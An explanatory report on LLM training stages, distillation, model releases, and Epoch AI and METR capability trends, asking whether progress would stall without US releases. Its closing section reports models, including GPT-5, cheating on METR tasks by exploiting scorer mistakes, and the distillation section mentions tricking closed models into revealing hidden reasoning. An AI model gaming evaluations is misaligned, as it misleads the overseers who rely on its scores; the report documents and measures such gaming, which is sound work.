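# How fast large language models have improved, and whether progress would stall if US providers stopped releasing them

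## What does it mean to release a model, and what could stopping mean?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude and, increasingly, "agents" that write software, search the web or operate other programs for a user. Their abilities have grown quickly since 2023. The strongest models come from a few American companies, and developers elsewhere, especially in China, are some months behind. One possible explanation for this small gap is that these developers rely on American releases, using the models, training on their answers and reading the papers. If so, American companies could slow foreign development by releasing nothing more. To test this idea, we need to know how developers build a model and what outsiders get when a company releases one.

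### How developers build a model

A model consists of a network design (its architecture) and a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights). Training sets those numbers, which determine what the network outputs. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training effort in compute, or processing power.

Most of a model's training text is used in pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable, repeating this trillions of times. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually full report from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes this process for a family of six models. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and this stage used most of the compute.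 The Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for its largest current model, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a lot but is bad at answering questions. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build several American open models, gives an example in his online textbook, the RLHF Book. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a strong base model answered George W. Bush, then continued with calendar trivia and fragments of what looked like web pages.

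Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this text came to about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and records of agents at work. The team also raised the amount of text the model can take in at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting abilities the base model already has, more than teaching new ones. Many developers add preference tuning, which trains the model towards answers that people, or models that imitate human preferences, score higher. Developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training.

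Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works by trial and error. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes several attempts, and a short program extracts the final number from each and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 if it isn't. Code is checked by running it against a set of tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times on the same problems. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) were the first models to use this method successfully. Both are reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

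*What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because training cannot reward an attempt that the model never makes. Good example answers are valuable partly because they bring a model to the point where some of its attempts succeed.

The order of these stages is conventional, and some developers change it. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, averaged them into one, and only then did the supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining accounts for most of the cost. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, small by current standards, took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining and mid-training took 47 of those days. For DeepSeek's R1, post-training (everything after mid-training) used about 5% of the compute,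 though Lambert expects that share to keep growing across the industry.

Cheap stages of training can still matter a lot. Lambert argues that the base model sets most of a model's potential and that post-training extracts it. When the Allen Institute for AI, the American non-profit behind Olmo, redid little more than the post-training of an earlier small model, its average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48. That is only one small model, but it suggests that a developer with a sound base model could gain a lot from someone else's good answers without the expense of training a new base model. Those answers would be of little use to a developer without a base model.

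### Two senses of distillation

A developer can get example answers from a stronger model instead of from people, then train its own model on them. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is distillation in today's loose sense. The word also has an older technical sense, and Lambert compares the two in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training.

In the technical sense of distillation, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student learns to match the teacher's full output probabilities. At every position in a text, a model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which has roughly 250,000 tokens in most of the K2-Horizon models. If q(k) is the teacher's probability for token k and p(k) is the student's, training minimises −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over the whole vocabulary. For the text "The capital of Australia is", the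 teacher might put 90% on Canberra and 6% on Sydney. The student learns to match these probabilities, including the teacher's ranking of Sydney as the most likely wrong answer. If the student is trained on written answers instead, its only target is "Canberra", and the sum reduces to −log p(Canberra), the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning.

Outsiders can rarely do the technical kind of distillation with a closed American model. They reach it through a paid programming interface (API), which returns text and at most the probabilities of a few of the likeliest tokens, not the full set. Matching token by token also requires teacher and student to divide text into tokens the same way, which is one reason the technique is common within a single company's model family. Closed APIs have also stopped returning reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that developers of reasoning models most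 want. Lambert describes two responses: tricking closed models into revealing their hidden traces, and switching to open models as teachers.

So the accusation that Chinese companies distil GPT or Claude concerns the loose sense. In a Chinese technical report, "distillation" may mean something else. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then had one final model write its own answers and used the specialists' probabilities to correct it token by token. All the teachers in that last step were DeepSeek's own models. A teacher can also contribute more than answers. Lambert points out that models now also write the questions, judge which of two responses is better and check results for reinforcement learning.

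### What outsiders get from a release

A company releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, either through a paid service (a closed release) or by publishing the weights. In a closed release, outsiders receive only the model's answers. The weights stay on the developer's machines or those of a licensed host, and the developer can refuse customers, log requests or withdraw the model.

With an open-weight release, anyone can download the model's parameters, run it on their own hardware and fine-tune it. They can also read its full probabilities and complete reasoning traces, which makes both kinds of distillation possible. The publisher cannot recall the copies but can attach legal conditions, though courts have tested few of them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) surveys these conditions. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen have used permissive licences. The licence for Kimi K3, from the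 Beijing company Moonshot AI, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) calls this a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, but Lambert counts it as a custom licence and not open source.

Open weights do not show how the developer made the model. A few groups, such as the Olmo and K2 teams, also publish the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. According to *K2-Horizon*, open releases disclose the methods for building the training data less often than anything else.

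A technical report is the developer's written account of its methods. It contains no usable model, but a competent team can learn a lot from it. The DeepSeek-V4 report describes a way of handling very long texts that, at a length of one million tokens, cuts the computation per token to 27% of what the company's previous model needed. Another developer can build that without sending DeepSeek a request. The K2 Team copied the depth and width of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, and followed a published DeepSeek design for the two that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Both designs came from Chinese companies, which is relevant to how much developers depend on American work.

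A developer can release the same model in several ways at different times. When Moonshot AI announced *Kimi K3* (2026), it made the model available immediately through an app and an API and promised the weights by 27 July 2026. It released the weights on that date, with a technical report and some of the training software.

### The main developers

Three American companies lead, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on a scale that combines many tests, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to the *AI in math* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed in November. All of these models are closed. American companies also publish weights, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI itself, which released the gpt-oss models.

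The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu, also called Z.ai. In October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on the cybersecurity index described on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Moonshot's latest model is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, though Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, its November flagship. There are fewer developers elsewhere. France has Mistral, and in South Korea, SK Telecom trained a 688-billion-parameter model from scratch (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) presents its model as "Korean sovereign AI", a national alternative to foreign systems.

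After Kimi K3 arrived, the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), a companion piece, reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding, the building of web pages and interfaces. Front-end coding is only one skill, though, and on the combined scale Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. This finding describes the public frontier, meaning the best of the released models. The full frontier also includes models that companies have built and kept for themselves, so nobody outside those companies can tell exactly where it is.

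### Benchmarks and saturation

All such rankings rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, such as a few thousand exam questions or a collection of software faults to repair. It is useful only while it separates better models from worse ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores cluster well below that maximum, the paper calls it stagnation, and a new kind of model may still score clearly higher.

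The saturation index measures how closely the top models' scores bunch together on a benchmark. It is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, so it approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. On a test of 2,500 questions where the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, the index is about 0.90. If the fifth model scores 75%, it falls to 0.02. Of the 60 benchmarks measured, 29 were highly saturated (0.7 or more). Older and shorter tests were more saturated, and keeping the questions secret did not visibly reduce saturation.

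The count of 29 is uncertain because it depends on a choice in the formula, which treats a test as if it had only the square root of its number of questions so that very large tests do not dominate. With the full 2,500 questions, the same two-point gap would give an index below 0.01, and the test would count as healthy. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this alternative, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. The index also measures only how closely scores are bunched, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

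Saturated tests distort comparisons between countries. Once the leading American models have maxed out a test, a foreign model that later matches their scores looks equal to them, however far behind it remains on harder work.

### Three ways to stop

"American companies stop releasing models" could describe three policies. The mildest is a foreign cut-off, in which companies keep releasing models at home but refuse customers abroad. Foreign developers would lose direct access to new closed models, and to existing ones if the rule covered those. They would still get some output from American models through resellers and from what American users post online. A serious cut-off would also have to end open-weight publication at home, because weights that any American can download can be copied by anyone.

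Under a release stop, US companies would keep training stronger models for their own use, but nobody outside those companies, in the US or abroad, would get them. The public frontier would stay where the last American release left it until a foreign developer passed it. The companies could retire the closed models they had already released or keep selling them. If they kept selling them, foreign developers could still train their own models on the outputs, but the American models producing those outputs would no longer improve.

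A development stop ends the training of new models as well. Closed models already on sale could stay on sale, since running them does not require training new ones. But US providers would no longer be building better models in private, and foreign developers would be trying to match models that had stopped improving.

Weights that are already published would remain available under every version of stopping. Copies of Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss are on computers around the world, and a later change of policy can at most affect the lawful use of some of them. Published technical reports would also stay in circulation.

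A stall is progress that stops or slows sharply. It differs from a longer lag, where lag is the time a follower needs to reach a score the leader has already reached. Suppose foreign models gain 12 points a year on some scale. If American releases end and the foreign gain drops to 10 while the American companies' internal models keep improving rapidly, the lag grows but progress has not stalled. If the foreign gain drops to 2, progress has stalled, even if the American companies have also stopped development and the lag is shrinking. The test for a stall is to compare the followers' pace with their own earlier pace, over a period long enough that one late or disappointing model does not decide the result.

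## How fast has overall capability risen?

To compare a developer's pace with its earlier pace, we need a measure that works across several years. Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Models from 2023 would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough for those of 2026, so no single test can measure how much models improved between those years.

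The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind funded the paper and that some DeepMind safety researchers worked on it. But Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

### How the index joins benchmarks

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives the chance of a correct answer to a question as

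σ(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the student or model, and b is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale. The slope, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The ECI uses a whole benchmark in place of the question, so the formula gives a model's expected score, and θ is the model's ECI. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

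Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 has an expected score of about 72% on ARC-AGI, from σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)), and 59% on WeirdML. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

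The same formula implies that benchmarks saturate. A model at 162 should score 97% on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 over 99%, so a 12-point difference in capability almost disappears. The same two models should score 79% and 91% on WeirdML, where the gap is still visible.

Models that took more than one test link the tests together. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a newer one scores 90%. On a hard test, the newer model scores 20% and the latest model scores 60%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts the newer model 22 points above the old one and the latest model another 18 points above that. The latest model is therefore 40 points above the old one, though the two never took the same test.

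Epoch AI jointly estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope. It uses only the benchmark scores, not release dates or compute, so it does not assume that newer models are better. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

### What a point means

Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them. The scale has no maximum, and a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130. Epoch AI intends equal gaps to represent equal improvements, so a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

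The same gain in ECI points raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. If a model scores 50% on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a gain of six points would raise its scores to about 78% on ARC-AGI and 62% on WeirdML, and a gain of 14 points would raise them to about 95% and 75%. The index also measures breadth, so a specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still get a low ECI.

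Individual scores are uncertain by a few points, so a lead of one or two points may be noise. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's June 2026 model, runs from 159 to 166, and GPT-4's runs from 121 to 130. Since November 2026, Epoch AI has used a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model and so a probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

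### From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

The table lists some of the reasoning and non-reasoning models that set records within their group. Epoch AI calculated the scores in September 2026, before it changed its method.

| Release | Model | Type | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | non-reasoning | 126 | 121–130 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | non-reasoning | 130 | fixed |
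| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | non-reasoning | 133 | 129–134 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | reasoning | 137 | 133–138 |
| December 2024 | o1 | reasoning | 143 | 141–144 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | non-reasoning | 138 | 135–139 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | reasoning | 150 | fixed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | reasoning | 155 | 153–157 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | reasoning | 162 | 159–166 |

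The best score rose by about 36 points in a little over three years, and most of the gain came late. Non-reasoning models gained 6 to 7 points in the 18 months after GPT-4, while reasoning models gained about 26 points in the 21 months from o1-mini to Fable 5.

Epoch AI fits separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only models that were the best of their type on release. The non-reasoning line uses ten models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and rises by 6 points a year. The reasoning line uses 13, from o1-mini to Fable 5, and rises by 14 points a year. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress on the non-reasoning line.

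### The November 2026 scores

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days and, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

Extending the reasoning line, which ends with Fable 5 in June, gives a forecast of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from about 164.5 to 174. The new models are about 6 points above the forecast, or five months ahead of the trend, and at the upper edge of the interval. The record rose almost 12 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, compared with the 6 points expected from the trend.

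This could be the start of a faster phase. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is now speeding up AI research, but caution that Fable's score is "just one data point". GPT-6.2 Astra adds a second, but two models released in the same month are weak evidence about the rate of progress.

The size of the surprise is also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 169 by November. A similar revision to Fable 5.2's score would shrink or widen the gap by half. The forecast is also based on scores from the older method, but that probably matters less, because the change in method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

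### Testing for acceleration

A rising series nearly always looks as if it bends somewhere, so the two lines alone don't establish that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested this on four measures:

- the ECI itself;
- the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks, built with the same kind of formula as the ECI;
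- a similar index built from WeirdML V2 alone.

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves. The simplest was one straight line, meaning a constant pace. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line whose slope could change once, at whichever date fit best. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

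A more flexible curve can fit past data better without predicting later data any better, so the researchers tested the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. They fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measured its errors on later models, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated this. For the ECI, the first cutoff was June 2024. The main measure was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. Reasoning models made this a hard test for a curve with a constant pace. For example, the line now fitted to non-reasoning models gives 134 for mid-December 2024, when o1 scored 143.

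The main conclusions also held across four ways of preparing the data. One version filled in the days between records, because companies that release models more often can appear to progress faster when they are only releasing smaller improvements.

Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. Across those three, a pair of separate lines predicted best, showing a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML.

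The evidence that progress has accelerated is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve. On individual measures, several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, and they disagree widely about the next few years. The winning curve benefited from hindsight, because the researchers split the models into two groups after learning that reasoning models were a major change.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, covering December 2021 to December 2025, avoided that problem by estimating the date of the change from the data. It found that the pace of improvement rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, with the break on 8 April 2024. That is five months before the first reasoning models, and the 90% interval for the date ends in August 2024, which is also before their release. Taken at face value, this suggests that something else started the acceleration.

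The early date is probably a product of the method, though. The earlier analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so it couldn't show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September 2024, the steeper line would have to start earlier to reach them. Epoch AI's current reasoning line shows this effect when extended backwards. It crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. An April break is therefore compatible with a jump in September.

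### Why the causes are hard to separate

At almost the same time, developers began using much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, models began writing long chains of reasoning, and companies began using more compute for each answer (inference compute). These changes depend on one another. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason at length, and generating the extra tokens takes more compute. The move from GPT-4o to o1 involved all three, so comparing the two models' scores cannot show how much each change contributed.

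Some pairs of models at least share the same pretraining. DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, and R1 scores 140 against V3's 133. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model. The "Thinking" version, which reasons at length, scores 145, and the "Instruct" version, which answers directly, scores 139. These gains of 7 and 6 points are close to the 5-point jump between Epoch AI's two lines, which suggests that reasoning, with the training and compute it requires, can account for the jump without a better base model.

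They don't explain why progress stayed faster afterwards. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so from March 2025 the label depends only on release date. The 14 points a year include gains from everything developers have improved since then, such as larger pretraining runs and better data. The non-reasoning series ends in February 2025, so there is no comparison group for estimating how fast models would have improved without reasoning.

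To separate the causes, a developer would have to train several versions of a model, changing the amount of reinforcement learning while holding answer length fixed, and then the reverse. The results would help show how much foreign developers depend on American ones, because developers can learn a training method from a technical report but must each pay for their own inference compute.

### How far to trust the trend

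The evidence for acceleration comes mainly from mathematics and programming, as the April study acknowledges. Companies have worked hard on both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less on tasks such as writing or giving advice, where answers are harder to check.

Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software, which show which models are relatively strong in each subject. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 164 for software and 170 for mathematics, meaning that its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. Fable 5.1 is relatively strong in software, with 167 compared with 164 overall. The scores don't show whether models in general have improved faster in mathematics than in software, because Epoch AI scales each subject to match the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific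 ECI* warns against using them for long-term trends. So 14 points a year is best understood as the pace on tasks with checkable answers.

A related criticism is that capability may not fit on one scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty works for both. It instead scores each test-taker on four abilities. The difference in what people and models find hard is a serious problem for placing humans on the index. It matters less for comparing language models with one another, although two models with the same ECI can still have quite different strengths.

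Scores also change after publication, because every new result enters the joint calculation and can shift the others. Most of these revisions are small. Between the analysis with data to December 2025 and the one from September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro went from 154.0 to 153.1, GPT-5.2 from 152.0 to 153.3 and GPT-4 from 125.8 to 126.2. The finding that progress roughly doubled in speed held in both analyses, with the estimated pace rising from 8 to 15 points a year in the earlier one and from 6 to 14 in the later one. These estimates differ partly because the analyses covered different periods and fitted their lines differently.

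The newest scores are less certain. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised the new method a week after Fable 5.2's release. Under the formula, no finite ability produces an expected score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI lowers perfect results to 99.9% before fitting. The choice of limit can affect a model's estimated ability. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points above it. The effect on ECI is smaller because each model's ECI depends on more than one test. But the strongest models have the most near-perfect results, so the limit affects the record scores more than those in the middle of the range.

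Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which would make the index overstate their models' general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open-weight and closed models.

The hardest question is what the rise means outside benchmarks. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the ECI to IQ, where the statistical model determines the size of each interval on the vertical axis. A different statistical model could stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others, which would change how much progress seems to have accelerated. The essay also argues that the similar acceleration in time horizons may come from a shared flaw in measurement. People design benchmarks with current models in mind,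 so two measures can be wrong in the same way. The time horizon is a partial check on the ECI because it is measured in human working time and does not depend on the ECI's formula. It still relies heavily on software tasks, so it is not fully independent evidence.

Even on a perfect scale, usefulness need not rise steadily with points. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean exponential growth in task length, with models handling tasks about seven times as long each year. Usefulness can also lag behind the score. Suppose a company will hand over a job only when a model succeeds 95% of the time, and success on that job follows WeirdML's slope. A model at 50% would need another 37 points, so at the current pace the company would get no use from it on that job for more than two and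 a half years, even though the ECI would rise steadily throughout.

Hong's test of real work gives good reason not to treat an ECI score of 174 as a measure of how much work a model can take over. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. However, the tasks came from a single research organisation, and a pass-or-fail result does not show how quickly models are approaching that standard.

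These doubts about the scale affect some uses of the index more than others. Stretching the vertical axis could change how sharply progress appears to have accelerated in 2024. The lag between two countries would stay the same, because it depends only on the models' release dates and the order of their scores.

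## How long a task can models complete, and how fast has that grown?

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. Unlike ECI points, this measure has an everyday meaning. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). On METR's software tasks, the longest time horizon has grown from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about a working week in autumn 2026.

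### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, including looking up a fact, training a classifier and much longer projects. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded,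 so it used an expert's figure instead.

Next, the model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR ignores how long the model takes, which is usually several times less than a person needs. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

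ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes, in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how steeply p falls each time t doubles. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that those families don't dominate the fit.

For a model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1.8 on a 16-minute task, where log₂(t) is 4, so the chance of success is 86%. On a 512-minute task (about eight and a half hours), the chance is 23%. The 50% horizon is 128 minutes, because the right-hand side equals zero at log₂(t) = 7. For 80% success, the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives log₂(t) = 4.69 and a horizon of 26 minutes.

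The doubling time comes from a second fit. METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and fits a straight line to the models that were the best available at release. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first fit does not use release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

### From seven months to four

In March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly 3.3-fold each year. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

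METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Many of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the new set gives a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161), or almost a sevenfold increase each year. The doubling time from 2019 onwards stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models.

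The table shows some of the January estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra is a forecaster who now works at METR.

| Release | Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
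| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted numbers from becoming extreme. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A penalty on β flattens the curve, and when a model succeeds on most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

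### How much the trend depends on the tasks

The change of task set in January changed the trend, even though most of the tasks stayed the same. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Over the 29 months between the two models, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old tasks, which implies a doubling every 6.2 months, and 61-fold on the new tasks, which implies a doubling every 4.9 months.

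Over shorter periods, the choice of tasks matters more. For models released since 2024, METR's doubling time fell from 109 days on the old tasks to 89 on the new ones, which raises the yearly increase from tenfold to 17-fold. METR also re-estimated fewer models on the new tasks, so the change in tasks may not explain the whole difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

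The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and predicted held-out results better when they let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

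This could make progress in 2024 look faster than it was. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour nine months later. Much of that rise crossed the flat stretch. But the flat stretch can't explain the faster growth since early 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, a year later, the horizon rose from one hour to about 12, doubling every 3.3 months. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is five months, which is still faster than the old seven-month trend.

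The human timings are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, estimated how uncertainty in those timings affects the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

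An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but does not change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible cause of such an error, which is that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. The public data don't show whether it did. If so, the long tasks would be harder than their recorded times suggest, and horizons would have grown faster than METR estimates.

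### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR can estimate the 50% point accurately only if its set includes enough tasks that the model fails. Few of the January tasks are long enough that the latest models fail them. Only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more, and METR timed people successfully on five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

When a model fails few tasks, the estimate of its 50% horizon depends heavily on the slope of the curve, β. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is about five hours if β is 0.6, nearly seven hours if β is 0.5, and 11 hours if β is 0.4. Results on tasks of an hour or less would do little to show which slope is right.

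The longer tasks in the January set helped at first, cutting the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But for the next model, Opus 4.6, the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, already called the new set "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

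Cheating makes the results even less certain. A model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scorer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using another AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning during its evaluation, which revealed many cases of cheating. For each model, METR now searches the runs for suspicious behaviour by hand and with language models, then has several people review the flagged runs and change scores where necessary. Any cheating they miss makes the estimated horizon too long, and because there are so few long tasks, a few false successes could change the estimate a lot.

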